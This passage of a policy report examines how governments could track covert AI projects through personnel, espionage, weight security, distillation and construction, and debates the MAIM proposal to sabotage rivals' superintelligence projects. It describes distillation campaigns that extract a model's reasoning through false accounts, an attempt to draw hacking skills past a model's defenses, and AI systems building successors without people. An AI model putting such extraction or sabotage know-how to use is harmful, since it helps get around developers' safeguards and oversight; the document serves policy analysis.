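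A catalog can merge two people, which can give a researcher foreign jobs and citations that belong to someone else, or split one person into two, which can hide a real stay abroad. The odd institutions suggest that merging may have inflated the number of researchers with American experience. The broad finding that DeepSeek relies mostly on people trained in China seems safe, but an agency trying to find out where one particular engineer went would need much better data.

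### Silence has become normal

The French physicists of 1939 refused to withhold their results partly because a competitor might publish first and get the credit. In AI, competition often gives a company a commercial reason to keep a better training method secret, as OpenAI did with o1, because publishing it would let rivals use it. A halt in publication is therefore much weaker evidence of a secret state project than it was in physics.

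A simple calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a laboratory has joined a secret state project, and that a laboratory in such a project would stop publishing 90 percent of the time. The result depends on how often other laboratories stop publishing anyway:

- If 10 percent do, the chance of a secret project given silence is (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32 percent.
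- If 80 percent do, it is (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8), or under 6 percent.

These percentages are invented, but they show that silence tells the analyst almost nothing once most laboratories are silent anyway.

The problem is worse for someone watching the United States than for someone watching China. The Economist notes that America's leading talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive companies, while China's culture of open models may encourage researchers to publish. It adds that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. It would therefore be a bigger change if DeepSeek stopped publishing than if an American company withheld one more method, but the reason could still be innocent, such as wanting to earn more from its models.

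If several competing Chinese companies stopped publishing on the same subject in the same month, a government order would be a more plausible explanation than separate business decisions. Even then, the order might be meant only to protect commercial technology from foreigners.

Travel limits raise the same difficulty. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports describe official advice and one company's restrictions on some of its staff, not a general travel ban. They suggest that China considers these people valuable, but not that they work on a secret military project. If many commercial researchers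 stay home, a researcher's absence from an American conference is weak evidence of such work.

### How many people would have to disappear?

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work relevant to advancing the frontier of AI. The lower figure covers technical staff at the leading companies. Counting every software engineer and chip-company employee would raise the total to tens of millions, but few of them have the skills needed. An intelligence agency could manage a list of tens of thousands of names more easily than a search of every server room in the world.

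A covert project would need only a small part of this group. The 150 people whom DeepSeek credited with research and engineering on V3 would be 0.75 percent of a population of 20,000. If a tenth of the 20,000 drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons, such as joining a secretive company or leaving the field, an analyst would have to check 2,000 innocent disappearances along with the 150 linked to the project, or about 13 false leads for each real one. If the project hid only a core team of 18, there would be about 111 false leads for each real one.

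Researchers who leave together are easier to notice. If all 31 researchers credited on every DeepSeek paper disappeared in the same month, rival companies would know within days. To attract less notice, a government could take two or three people from each of 50 organizations, or train new graduates, but its team would never have worked together, and building a frontier model takes practical experience.

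The easiest way to hide the staff is to leave them where they are. A government could ask a known company to do secret work in its existing offices, and its researchers could keep their public job titles and publish an occasional harmless paper, so nobody would have to disappear from view. Peierls's check of lecture lists would likewise have missed physicists who kept lecturing and worked on a bomb in the afternoons.

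An international ban on frontier research would change what analysts should look for. Scher guesses that effort on such research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Thousands of researchers would stop publishing to obey the law, so a search like Flerov's would find that papers had stopped everywhere. The researchers' new jobs would be more informative. For example, it would be suspicious if 40 former specialists in large training runs all joined the same obscure logistics company.

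Scher suggests that violators who oppose a ban on principle might also reveal themselves by publishing their findings or organizing events. The IAEA already collects and analyzes scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks an AI inspectorate could do the same. This might catch a defiant academic, but a government project would presumably not publish its findings.

### When AI does the research

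All of this evidence depends on a project needing many skilled people. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is weak evidence of the exact share, because Anthropic was reporting on itself and used its own models to rate the work. The figure also measures work rather than jobs, and a company could use the help to do more research with the same staff.

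A covert project could use AI to hire fewer people. If AI did 26 percent of the work of 150 researchers, the project would need 111 people for the same total output. If AI did 90 percent, the project would need 15. Real projects wouldn't shrink in exact proportion, because people would still have to choose the problems and check the results. Those who remained might also be senior researchers, whose absence is easier to notice. But 15 people could easily keep their public jobs, so an analyst would find almost no career changes.

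Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. He adds that monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. But it would require access to the computers, because a data center looks much the same from outside whether its models are doing research or answering customers.

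More AI systems doing research would also need more chips, so part of the evidence would shift from people to hardware. That helps a tracker only if the tracker can detect the extra chips. The developers with the best models can automate the most research, and they also have the largest data centers in which to hide it. Personnel evidence is therefore likely to weaken first for the leading developers, whose progress rivals most want to track.

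## Would spies learn more from AI companies than they did from weapons programs?

When published papers and employees' careers reveal little about an AI developer, a foreign agency can still recruit someone inside it or break into its computers. Soviet intelligence had great success with recruits in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs, but a foreign agency would probably find it even easier to steal secrets from an American AI company. American agencies have a much harder time getting inside Chinese companies.

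### What the atomic spies took

According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. The two most important spies were Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and was sent to work on the American bomb project, and Ted Hall, an American physicist who volunteered at 19. Two spies separately gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The second copy was valuable because the first might have been an American trick, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to believe they would be executed if their first test failed. Other spies supplied plans of the Oak Ridge enrichment plant and a tiny sample of uranium-235.

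Hall told the Soviets that their country should know about the bomb and "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction" so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. The information he and the others handed over also helped the Soviets copy the American project.

### One engineer and 2,000 pages

Fuchs had to meet a courier to pass on what he knew. An AI company keeps its code, test results and training plans as files on networked computers. An employee can copy them quickly, and a hacker may be able to steal them without an employee's help.

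The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors showed the jury evidence that he took more than 2,000 pages, a fifth as many as all the atomic spies took together. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

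During the same period, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document on Google's system of ten thousand chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company. He was still working at Google in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload.

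In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the sanctions that followed in October.

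The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggested that spying for money might be more common in AI than it was in the Manhattan Project, partly because penalties are lower in private industry. Ding's sentence is consistent with that suggestion, though one case can't prove it.

Two other recent cases are much less certain. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job after admitting to an affair with a business associate whom US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated, that Nvidia's board sees no reason to think the affair compromised national security, and that a former MI6 director says nobody has offered solid evidence either way. In September, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, alleged that a Chinese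 institute had funded British AI research and passed it to China's main spy agency. More than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it. China has long denied such accusations.

None of these cases involved a model's weights. Ding's files would have shown a foreign agency how Google trains models, but probably not how good its next model would be. A spy would need test results or the model itself to learn that.

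### How well do AI companies protect their secrets?

How much spies can learn from an AI company's employees depends on how many of them can open the important files, not on how many work there. AI companies employ thousands of people who might become sources, but a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 at its peak, and most of them never saw a bomb design. To protect model weights, RAND (2024), a US research organization, recommended keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. None of its top-priority measures was in wide use at the time, though RAND thought companies could adopt all of them within a year.

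RAND also set out five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 covers attackers between amateurs and organized criminals. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) defines level 3 as 262 controls against organized crime and disloyal insiders, and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. Level 4 covers state operations short of the most determined, and level 5 is for the most capable states making a serious effort. Attackers differ widely in ability. In one example from the 2024 study, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while a top state has more than an 80 percent chance.

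In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. But some supporting evidence is on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers' advanced methods. It did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

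These statements describe what a state could probably do. They are not evidence that China or anyone else has done it, though a successful break-in might never become public.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the gap will be hard to close because secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, describes a level 5 data center that developers could build now with proven technology. It would only run finished models, with limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work under those restrictions, so training systems would remain exposed for longer.

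### Why China is harder to enter

In 1944, Hall could approach a Soviet representative in New York. A Chinese engineer who wanted to approach an American representative today would face a security service with cameras, facial recognition and years of stored data. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, explains how AI makes such contact harder to hide. When an intelligence officer brushes past someone in the street, software can flag a possible exchange, identify the other person and order extra surveillance. Even if nobody notices at the time, investigators can go back through the recordings months later.

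Staffing shows the same imbalance. More than half of DeepSeek's credited researchers have apparently never worked or studied outside China, and some of its staff reportedly had to hand in their passports. American companies recruit worldwide and their staff travel freely, which gives foreign agencies more chances to meet them but is also one reason the companies are good. The Manhattan Project faced a similar tradeoff. Excluding every foreign-born scientist with unwelcome politics would have kept out Fuchs and perhaps others it badly needed, but not Hall, who was born in the United States.

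China also puts more people into the effort. One European agency estimates that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state, and in 2023 the FBI said that China-backed hackers outnumbered its cyber staff by at least 50 to one. Mint reports both figures, but they come from China's opponents, and neither shows how many of these people work on AI. But Chinese intelligence certainly follows AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the minister in charge of it named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a September article about threats to China.

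Most Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. American agencies can therefore get these models without a spy, while the best American models stay on company servers. For unreleased models, or if Chinese companies became more secretive, the agencies would need sources they may not have. According to a leading senator, their penetration of Chinese technology companies was still low in early 2025.

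### Secrets that few people know or understand

A spy inside an AI company may not learn its most important secret. Suppose 18 of the company's 150 researchers know about a breakthrough. A source recruited at random has a 12 percent chance of being one of them, and three sources have a 32 percent chance of including at least one. Real sources would do somewhat better, because colleagues talk. A hacker could do much better if the breakthrough was recorded on a system they could access. But neither recruiting researchers nor hacking the company is likely to reveal what a minister plans to do with the model, and the developers themselves may not know how capable it is.

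The agency also has to understand what it hears. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served as a CIA case officer, warns that officers in the field may not recognize valuable information about AI. Unless headquarters has asked for something specific, an officer who hears about a new training method might not report it. Useful information also ranges widely, from chip supply chains and evasion of export controls to model performance and cases in which developers lost control of a system. Mulligan thinks basic training for every officer would help more than a few experts, since headquarters can supply expertise when needed. That seems reasonable for spotting leads, but judging whether a stolen experiment is important would still take people who could earn far more at AI companies.

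Some knowledge is hard to steal in any form. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research "taste," a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing that students develop over years of working with good researchers. A thief who copies every file on a failed experiment may save months by not repeating it, but may not learn why a senior researcher had expected it to fail.

Fabrication is a growing problem too. A would-be informant with a plausible job title can now use a language model to invent consistent colleagues, projects and documents. The informant known as Curveball deceived US agencies about Iraq's mobile laboratories without that help. Stolen model weights are less vulnerable to fabrication because the agency can run the model and test what it can do. The company could still have left an older model for a thief to find, so the test would show only the minimum of the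 company's capabilities.

### Why human sources may gain value anyway

Mulligan expects human intelligence to matter more as AI spreads, mainly because technical collection is becoming cheap. Anyone can now order satellite images that show objects about 30 centimeters across, and AI will help analyze them. He compares this to betting on horse races. Statistical models made gamblers rich when only a few had them, but now that every serious gambler has one, the advantage comes from what the models miss. Similarly, if every government can find the large data centers, the advantage will go to the one with a source who knows what is happening inside.

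He also expects false information to overwhelm electronic spying. Suppose officials in a rival state make 100 phone calls a day that are worth intercepting, and its security service adds 1,000 convincing fakes. If an agency intercepted them all, only one call in 11 would be real. A human source who knows which meetings took place could identify the real ones.

The article contains no data on how well human sources perform, and its author comes from the profession he is defending. It also argues that AI makes a human source more valuable but harder to meet. Still, its main point fits what outsiders can see of AI. They can count large buildings fairly well, but they can't tell what the chips inside are doing. Defectors from Biopreparat supplied the same kind of missing information about biological weapons.

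AI researchers may also have unusual reasons to talk. Mulligan notes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work. Some might want their country's rival to lose, but others worry more about AI that nobody can control. A recruiter would have to persuade this second group that his government would handle AI more safely. Hall had a similar motive when he sought to prevent an American monopoly.

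### A stolen design needed plutonium, but a stolen model needs only chips

Even with the bomb design, the Soviet Union had to build reactors, make plutonium and extract it. Its first test came four years after the American one. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet program, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

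Model weights are much closer to a finished weapon. Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte:

- Size of the file: 1 terabyte, which fits on a small portable disk.
- Time to copy it over a connection of one gigabit a second: 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.
- Chips needed to hold it: 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes of memory in each H100 = 13, so two servers with eight chips each could run it.

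At the 1,300 watts per chip used earlier, the two servers would draw about 21 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to notice.

A stolen model running on two servers can help a small team of hackers, but serving a country or doing the work of a large research staff would take many more chips. The model also goes out of date as its owner trains better ones. The thief can't learn how to build the next one from the model alone, although files like Ding's could help.

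The theft would be very hard for anyone tracking the thief to account for, though. An analyst might have correctly counted a rival's chips and estimated that its models were six months behind. Copying one model successfully would close that gap overnight, without any new construction, and the original would still be in place.

Spying can also weaken controls on materials. After the war, the Western powers tried to keep good uranium ore from the Soviet Union, which made it slow and expensive to produce enough uranium-235 for the simpler type of bomb. The stolen design let Soviet scientists use plutonium instead, which they could make from poorer ore. Limits on chip exports to China have the same weakness, because stealing a training method that halves the compute needed is as useful as doubling the number of chips.

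Observing a weapons program was mostly separate from stealing from it. A satellite that photographs a reactor can't remove its plutonium, so the United States and the Soviet Union could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. In an AI company, a hacker who reaches the test results may need only a few more steps to reach the model's weights. The company can't tell whether the intruder wants to monitor its progress or steal the model, and the intruder's government has strong reasons to do both. States are unlikely to tolerate that kind of observation, even though each might find it useful to know that a rival was not about to pull ahead.

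### Taking capability without a spy

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's capability by using it as a customer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four methods. A developer can have the stronger model write training examples, get it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from existing data, or have it grade the answers of the model in training. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, so securing them doesn't prevent distillation. Many companies distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission, and the dispute is about distillation through false accounts and against the owner's rules.

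Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes accusations against several Chinese developers. The table gives figures from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The last column spreads each total evenly over the whole period.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
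| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June to July | 56,000 |

Anthropic says that Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, and turned to an older one when Fable's defenses were harder to beat.

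These are allegations from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Its estimates have also grown quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba since April. But OpenAI has made similar accusations, and Google has described such campaigns without naming the companies. On September 8, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese developers, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

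China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the agencies published no evidence. The companies have said less. Moonshot attributes the gains of its Kimi K3 model to changes in design. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not answer Global Times' request for comment on the June accusation. They quote a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in its September report.

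The ministry's reply defends distillation in general but doesn't address the false accounts, the most specific part of the accusation. The scale of the activity therefore seems more credible than any estimate of what it achieved. CNAS cites an estimate that an earlier 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says each company's share would exceed one of DeepSeek-R1's main training datasets "by orders of magnitude." That dataset had about 6.4 billion tokens, so if the three companies split the total equally, each share would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of data, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they used or how much it helped.

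To measure the benefit of distillation, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate that benefit. Chinese models are closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming is easier to distill or because Chinese companies put more effort into skills they can sell.

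Distillation also lets the owner of the stronger model learn about its rivals. Anthropic could see which Qwen versions Alibaba was training, and says Alibaba's engineers also used Claude for model design and training infrastructure. The forwarded questions exposed other secrets. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who asked about a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Other traffic contained working passwords for a Russian government database. An engineer who asks a foreign chatbot for help with unpublished research reveals his work to its owner without being recruited. This source would disappear if China's developers switched to their own models, and privacy promises limit what cloud companies can pass on.

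### What tighter security would hide

Companies that fear theft have good reasons to follow RAND's advice. They can isolate their computers, let fewer employees see the weights, check customers' identities and hide more of a model's reasoning. Each step also removes a way for a foreign agency to follow their progress. If a company cuts the number of people who can see its best model from 1,000 to 50, the agency has 950 fewer potential recruits, and fewer whistleblowers could report a violation of an agreement. Identity checks also keep the agency from secretly testing the model through an anonymous account.

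Better security at AI companies would make chip counts a more reliable guide to what rivals can build. Rivals who can steal or distill a model may have far more capability than their own chips could have produced. Better security at American companies would therefore help analysts who count China's chips, while Chinese analysts would learn less about the models inside those companies.

Companies may also choose not to adopt the highest levels of security. Rosen says isolating systems and limiting access could slow the development of new models. A company that expects competitors to catch up in six months will hesitate to accept even a short delay.

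### Inspectors face a similar conflict

This problem remains even when the inspected state consents to inspections and decides who comes in, because inspectors also see things they did not come for. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The United States wanted more visits because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit would also have given its inspectors another chance to spy.

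The same thing could happen with an agreement to declare large training runs. To check that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilize its computers and how a company organizes its most valuable work. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, and its rival, now less sure that the first state is complying, demands more. Better analysis can make this worse, because each record reveals more when software combines it with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. He gives no measurements, and he assumes that both states want early warning enough to accept some monitoring.

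Inspectors still have one advantage over spies, because the two sides can agree in advance on what inspectors may learn, while a spy will take whatever he can reach. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what information left the site. For example, a device might report only that a run stayed below an agreed limit. Researchers have tested a method of this kind on six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work against a hostile government.

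The 1963 negotiators settled their dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, because only those would have needed inspectors. An AI agreement reached the same way would cover the large data centers that satellites can find but leave out most of what developers do inside them.

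## Would a warning about AI come in time, and what if it were wrong?

Intelligence is always somewhat out of date when it reaches a government, because agents have to deliver their reports, analysts have to compare them, and agencies have to agree on a text. In 2007, US agencies took about five months to get from their June draft on Iran to the November estimate that reversed it. How much such a delay matters depends on how fast the program being watched changes.

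### Nuclear programs grow by addition, AI by doubling

Enrichment plants take years to build. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge took about two years under wartime priority, from 1943 to 1945. Urenco's centrifuge plant in New Mexico took about four, from the start of construction in 2006 to the first enriched uranium in 2010. Secret programs can be much slower. Iran got its first centrifuge blueprints in 1987, and 20 years later US analysts still thought it would probably need at least three more years to make enough uranium for a bomb.

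Once a plant is running, it can make one bomb's worth of uranium quickly. Analysts call the time this takes the *breakout time*. Take a plant that can produce ten bombs' worth a year from natural uranium, which requires 45,000 separative work units a year:

- Starting from natural uranium: 4,500 ÷ 45,000 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.
- Starting from reactor fuel with 4 percent uranium-235, and leaving waste with 0.7 percent: 1,240 ÷ 45,000 = 0.028 years, or ten days.

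The second route requires a stock of about 680 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and the time given for it doesn't include rearranging the centrifuges. Engineers must then turn the uranium into a weapon. But a state that already has an enrichment plant can leave its rivals very little time to react.

An old estimate of a nuclear stockpile stays useful, though, because a plant adds roughly the same amount each year. Suppose a plant has made 10 bombs' worth of weapon-grade uranium a year for five years when an agency gets its last good report. A year later, the agency's estimate is still 50 bombs' worth but the true figure is 60, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.2.

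AI capabilities have been growing much faster by the most common measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Several estimates from 2026 put its doubling time at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 percent success. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January, gives 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019.

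If a quantity doubles every D months, a figure that is L months old understates it by a factor of 2^(L/D). For example, a quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, so a year-old figure is too low by a factor of eight.

| Age of the information | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times too low | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
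| 12 months | 17 | 8 | 3.3 |

The same formula converts the following country's lag into a ratio of time horizons. In CAISI's tests, Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones, which corresponds to a time horizon between a half and a quarter as long.

Old information also makes each side overestimate its position relative to the other, because a government knows its own latest model but only an earlier version of its rival's. If the follower is six months behind and the leader's information is six months old, the leader will think it is twelve months ahead, or eightfold instead of 2.8-fold. A follower with equally old information will think it has caught up. This problem is small for published models, which foreign agencies can test within weeks, but it could be serious for models that developers keep internal.

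### How much power is in an eightfold error?

A model that can do tasks eight times as long does not make its owner eight times as powerful. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so how long the doubling has continued among the best models is uncertain. A government also has to turn a capability into something it can use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many of the advantages to take years to appear, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. If a model designs a better drone and the factory needs three years to produce it, a rival that learns about the model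 a year late still has two years to respond.

Mazarr, a RAND researcher, also expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single late warning would be decisive. But two uses of AI need no factory. A government can use a model that finds software flaws as soon as training ends, and a developer can use a model that does AI research to help build its successor. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had already been hacked. An eightfold error that may matter little for drones could therefore matter immediately for hacking.

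### Construction gives early warning of scale

Large data centers take many months to build, and outsiders can watch the work. xAI says it built the first Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. An analyst who spots such a site when digging starts would therefore have between four months and two years of warning that a rival is about to have much more compute. At a four-month doubling time, that is one to six doublings.

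Owners often give even earlier notice by announcing sites before they open. Such sites accounted for more than half of the Chinese AI computing power that Strider and SCSP counted in early 2025. Power lines, substations and chip orders also come before the first training run.

This has limits. xAI saved time by using an existing factory building, and a developer with a large data center can start a new project without building anything. Within two months, Zhipu made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than its predecessor, using the same base model. So outsiders can often tell a year ahead that a rival will have more chips, but may not learn what it achieved with them until months afterward. US intelligence had a similar problem before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, when it knew about the plants but misjudged the date.

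### A strategy that depends on good warning

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and if every state expected this, none would try.

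The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might start by secretly degrading a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The limited first steps would give the rival a chance to back down.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible and easy to attribute. Nuclear retaliation also works after the attack, as long as enough weapons survive. Under MAIM, a state must recognize a dangerous project and act before it is finished. MAIM therefore depends more on intelligence than almost any other proposal for managing AI rivalry.

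In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a rough probability. China expects American superintelligence to strip it of its power (70 percent), it responds with sabotage that delays the United States by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show how an argument can be more likely to fail than to work even when each step is likely.

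### Arnold's four objections

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can't observe one another well enough for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the race would be calm without MAIM, but it doesn't show that states could see enough to make MAIM work.

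Arnold first objects that chips, compute and data centers are unreliable measures of progress. He wants states to also track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, and cites the surprise over DeepSeek. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and that security at most AI companies is lax, so a capable state can find out what it needs. Arnold's objection still holds, especially for American analysts watching China, because the United States has much less access to Chinese companies than China has to American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer would also stop working if American companies improved their security. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not want companies to reach RAND's highest security level.

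His second objection is that a breakthrough might take effect before rivals understood it, and a state that feared this might attack early. The dispute is over the speed of *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people and build better successors. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks recursion could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

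Nobody has seen a recursion, so neither estimate has direct evidence behind it. But even a recursion that took months may leave little time for a warning. If agencies needed five months to reach agreement, as they did on Iran, capabilities that doubled every four months would grow 2.4-fold in that time, and a recursion would presumably go faster. Agencies can work faster in an emergency, but they would skip some of the checks that prevent false alarms. This objection therefore still holds for a recursion of a few months but is much weaker for one of several years. A very slow recursion would also be less likely to give anyone a decisive lead.

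The third objection, that development will spread across many companies and sites, is weaker for now. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models. But the largest projects still need huge data centers, which outsiders can find, and an intelligence agency can follow the few companies that own them. The objection will get stronger if developers learn to train models at scattered sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better hardware and algorithms to make any such deterrence temporary.

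Arnold's last objection is that spying itself could cause escalation, since a state can use the same access to monitor a rival or to steal from it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies spy on rivals anyway, because that is their job. They are right, but MAIM adds sabotage as a third possible purpose. A company that finds foreign code in its training cluster would also have to consider that the code might be there to wreck its next model.

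MAIM would also give governments good reason to hide AI progress, because progress could bring an attack. AI companies now advertise their progress to attract customers and investors. Arnold expects states under MAIM to spread false information to look further behind than they are. The threat of sabotage would itself reduce the visibility that MAIM needs, so the reply that these problems exist in any race doesn't cover this one.

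Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will push states toward inspections and other verification. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular. A state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten other targets to force a rival to open its data centers, but MIRI considers that unprecedented and expects states to resist the blackmail. Verification that both sides agreed to for other reasons would avoid this circularity.

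### What would each mistake cost?

Arnold gives an example of each mistake. In the false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing to build superintelligence, and sabotages the effort. China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. It retaliates, and the conflict escalates. In the miss, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

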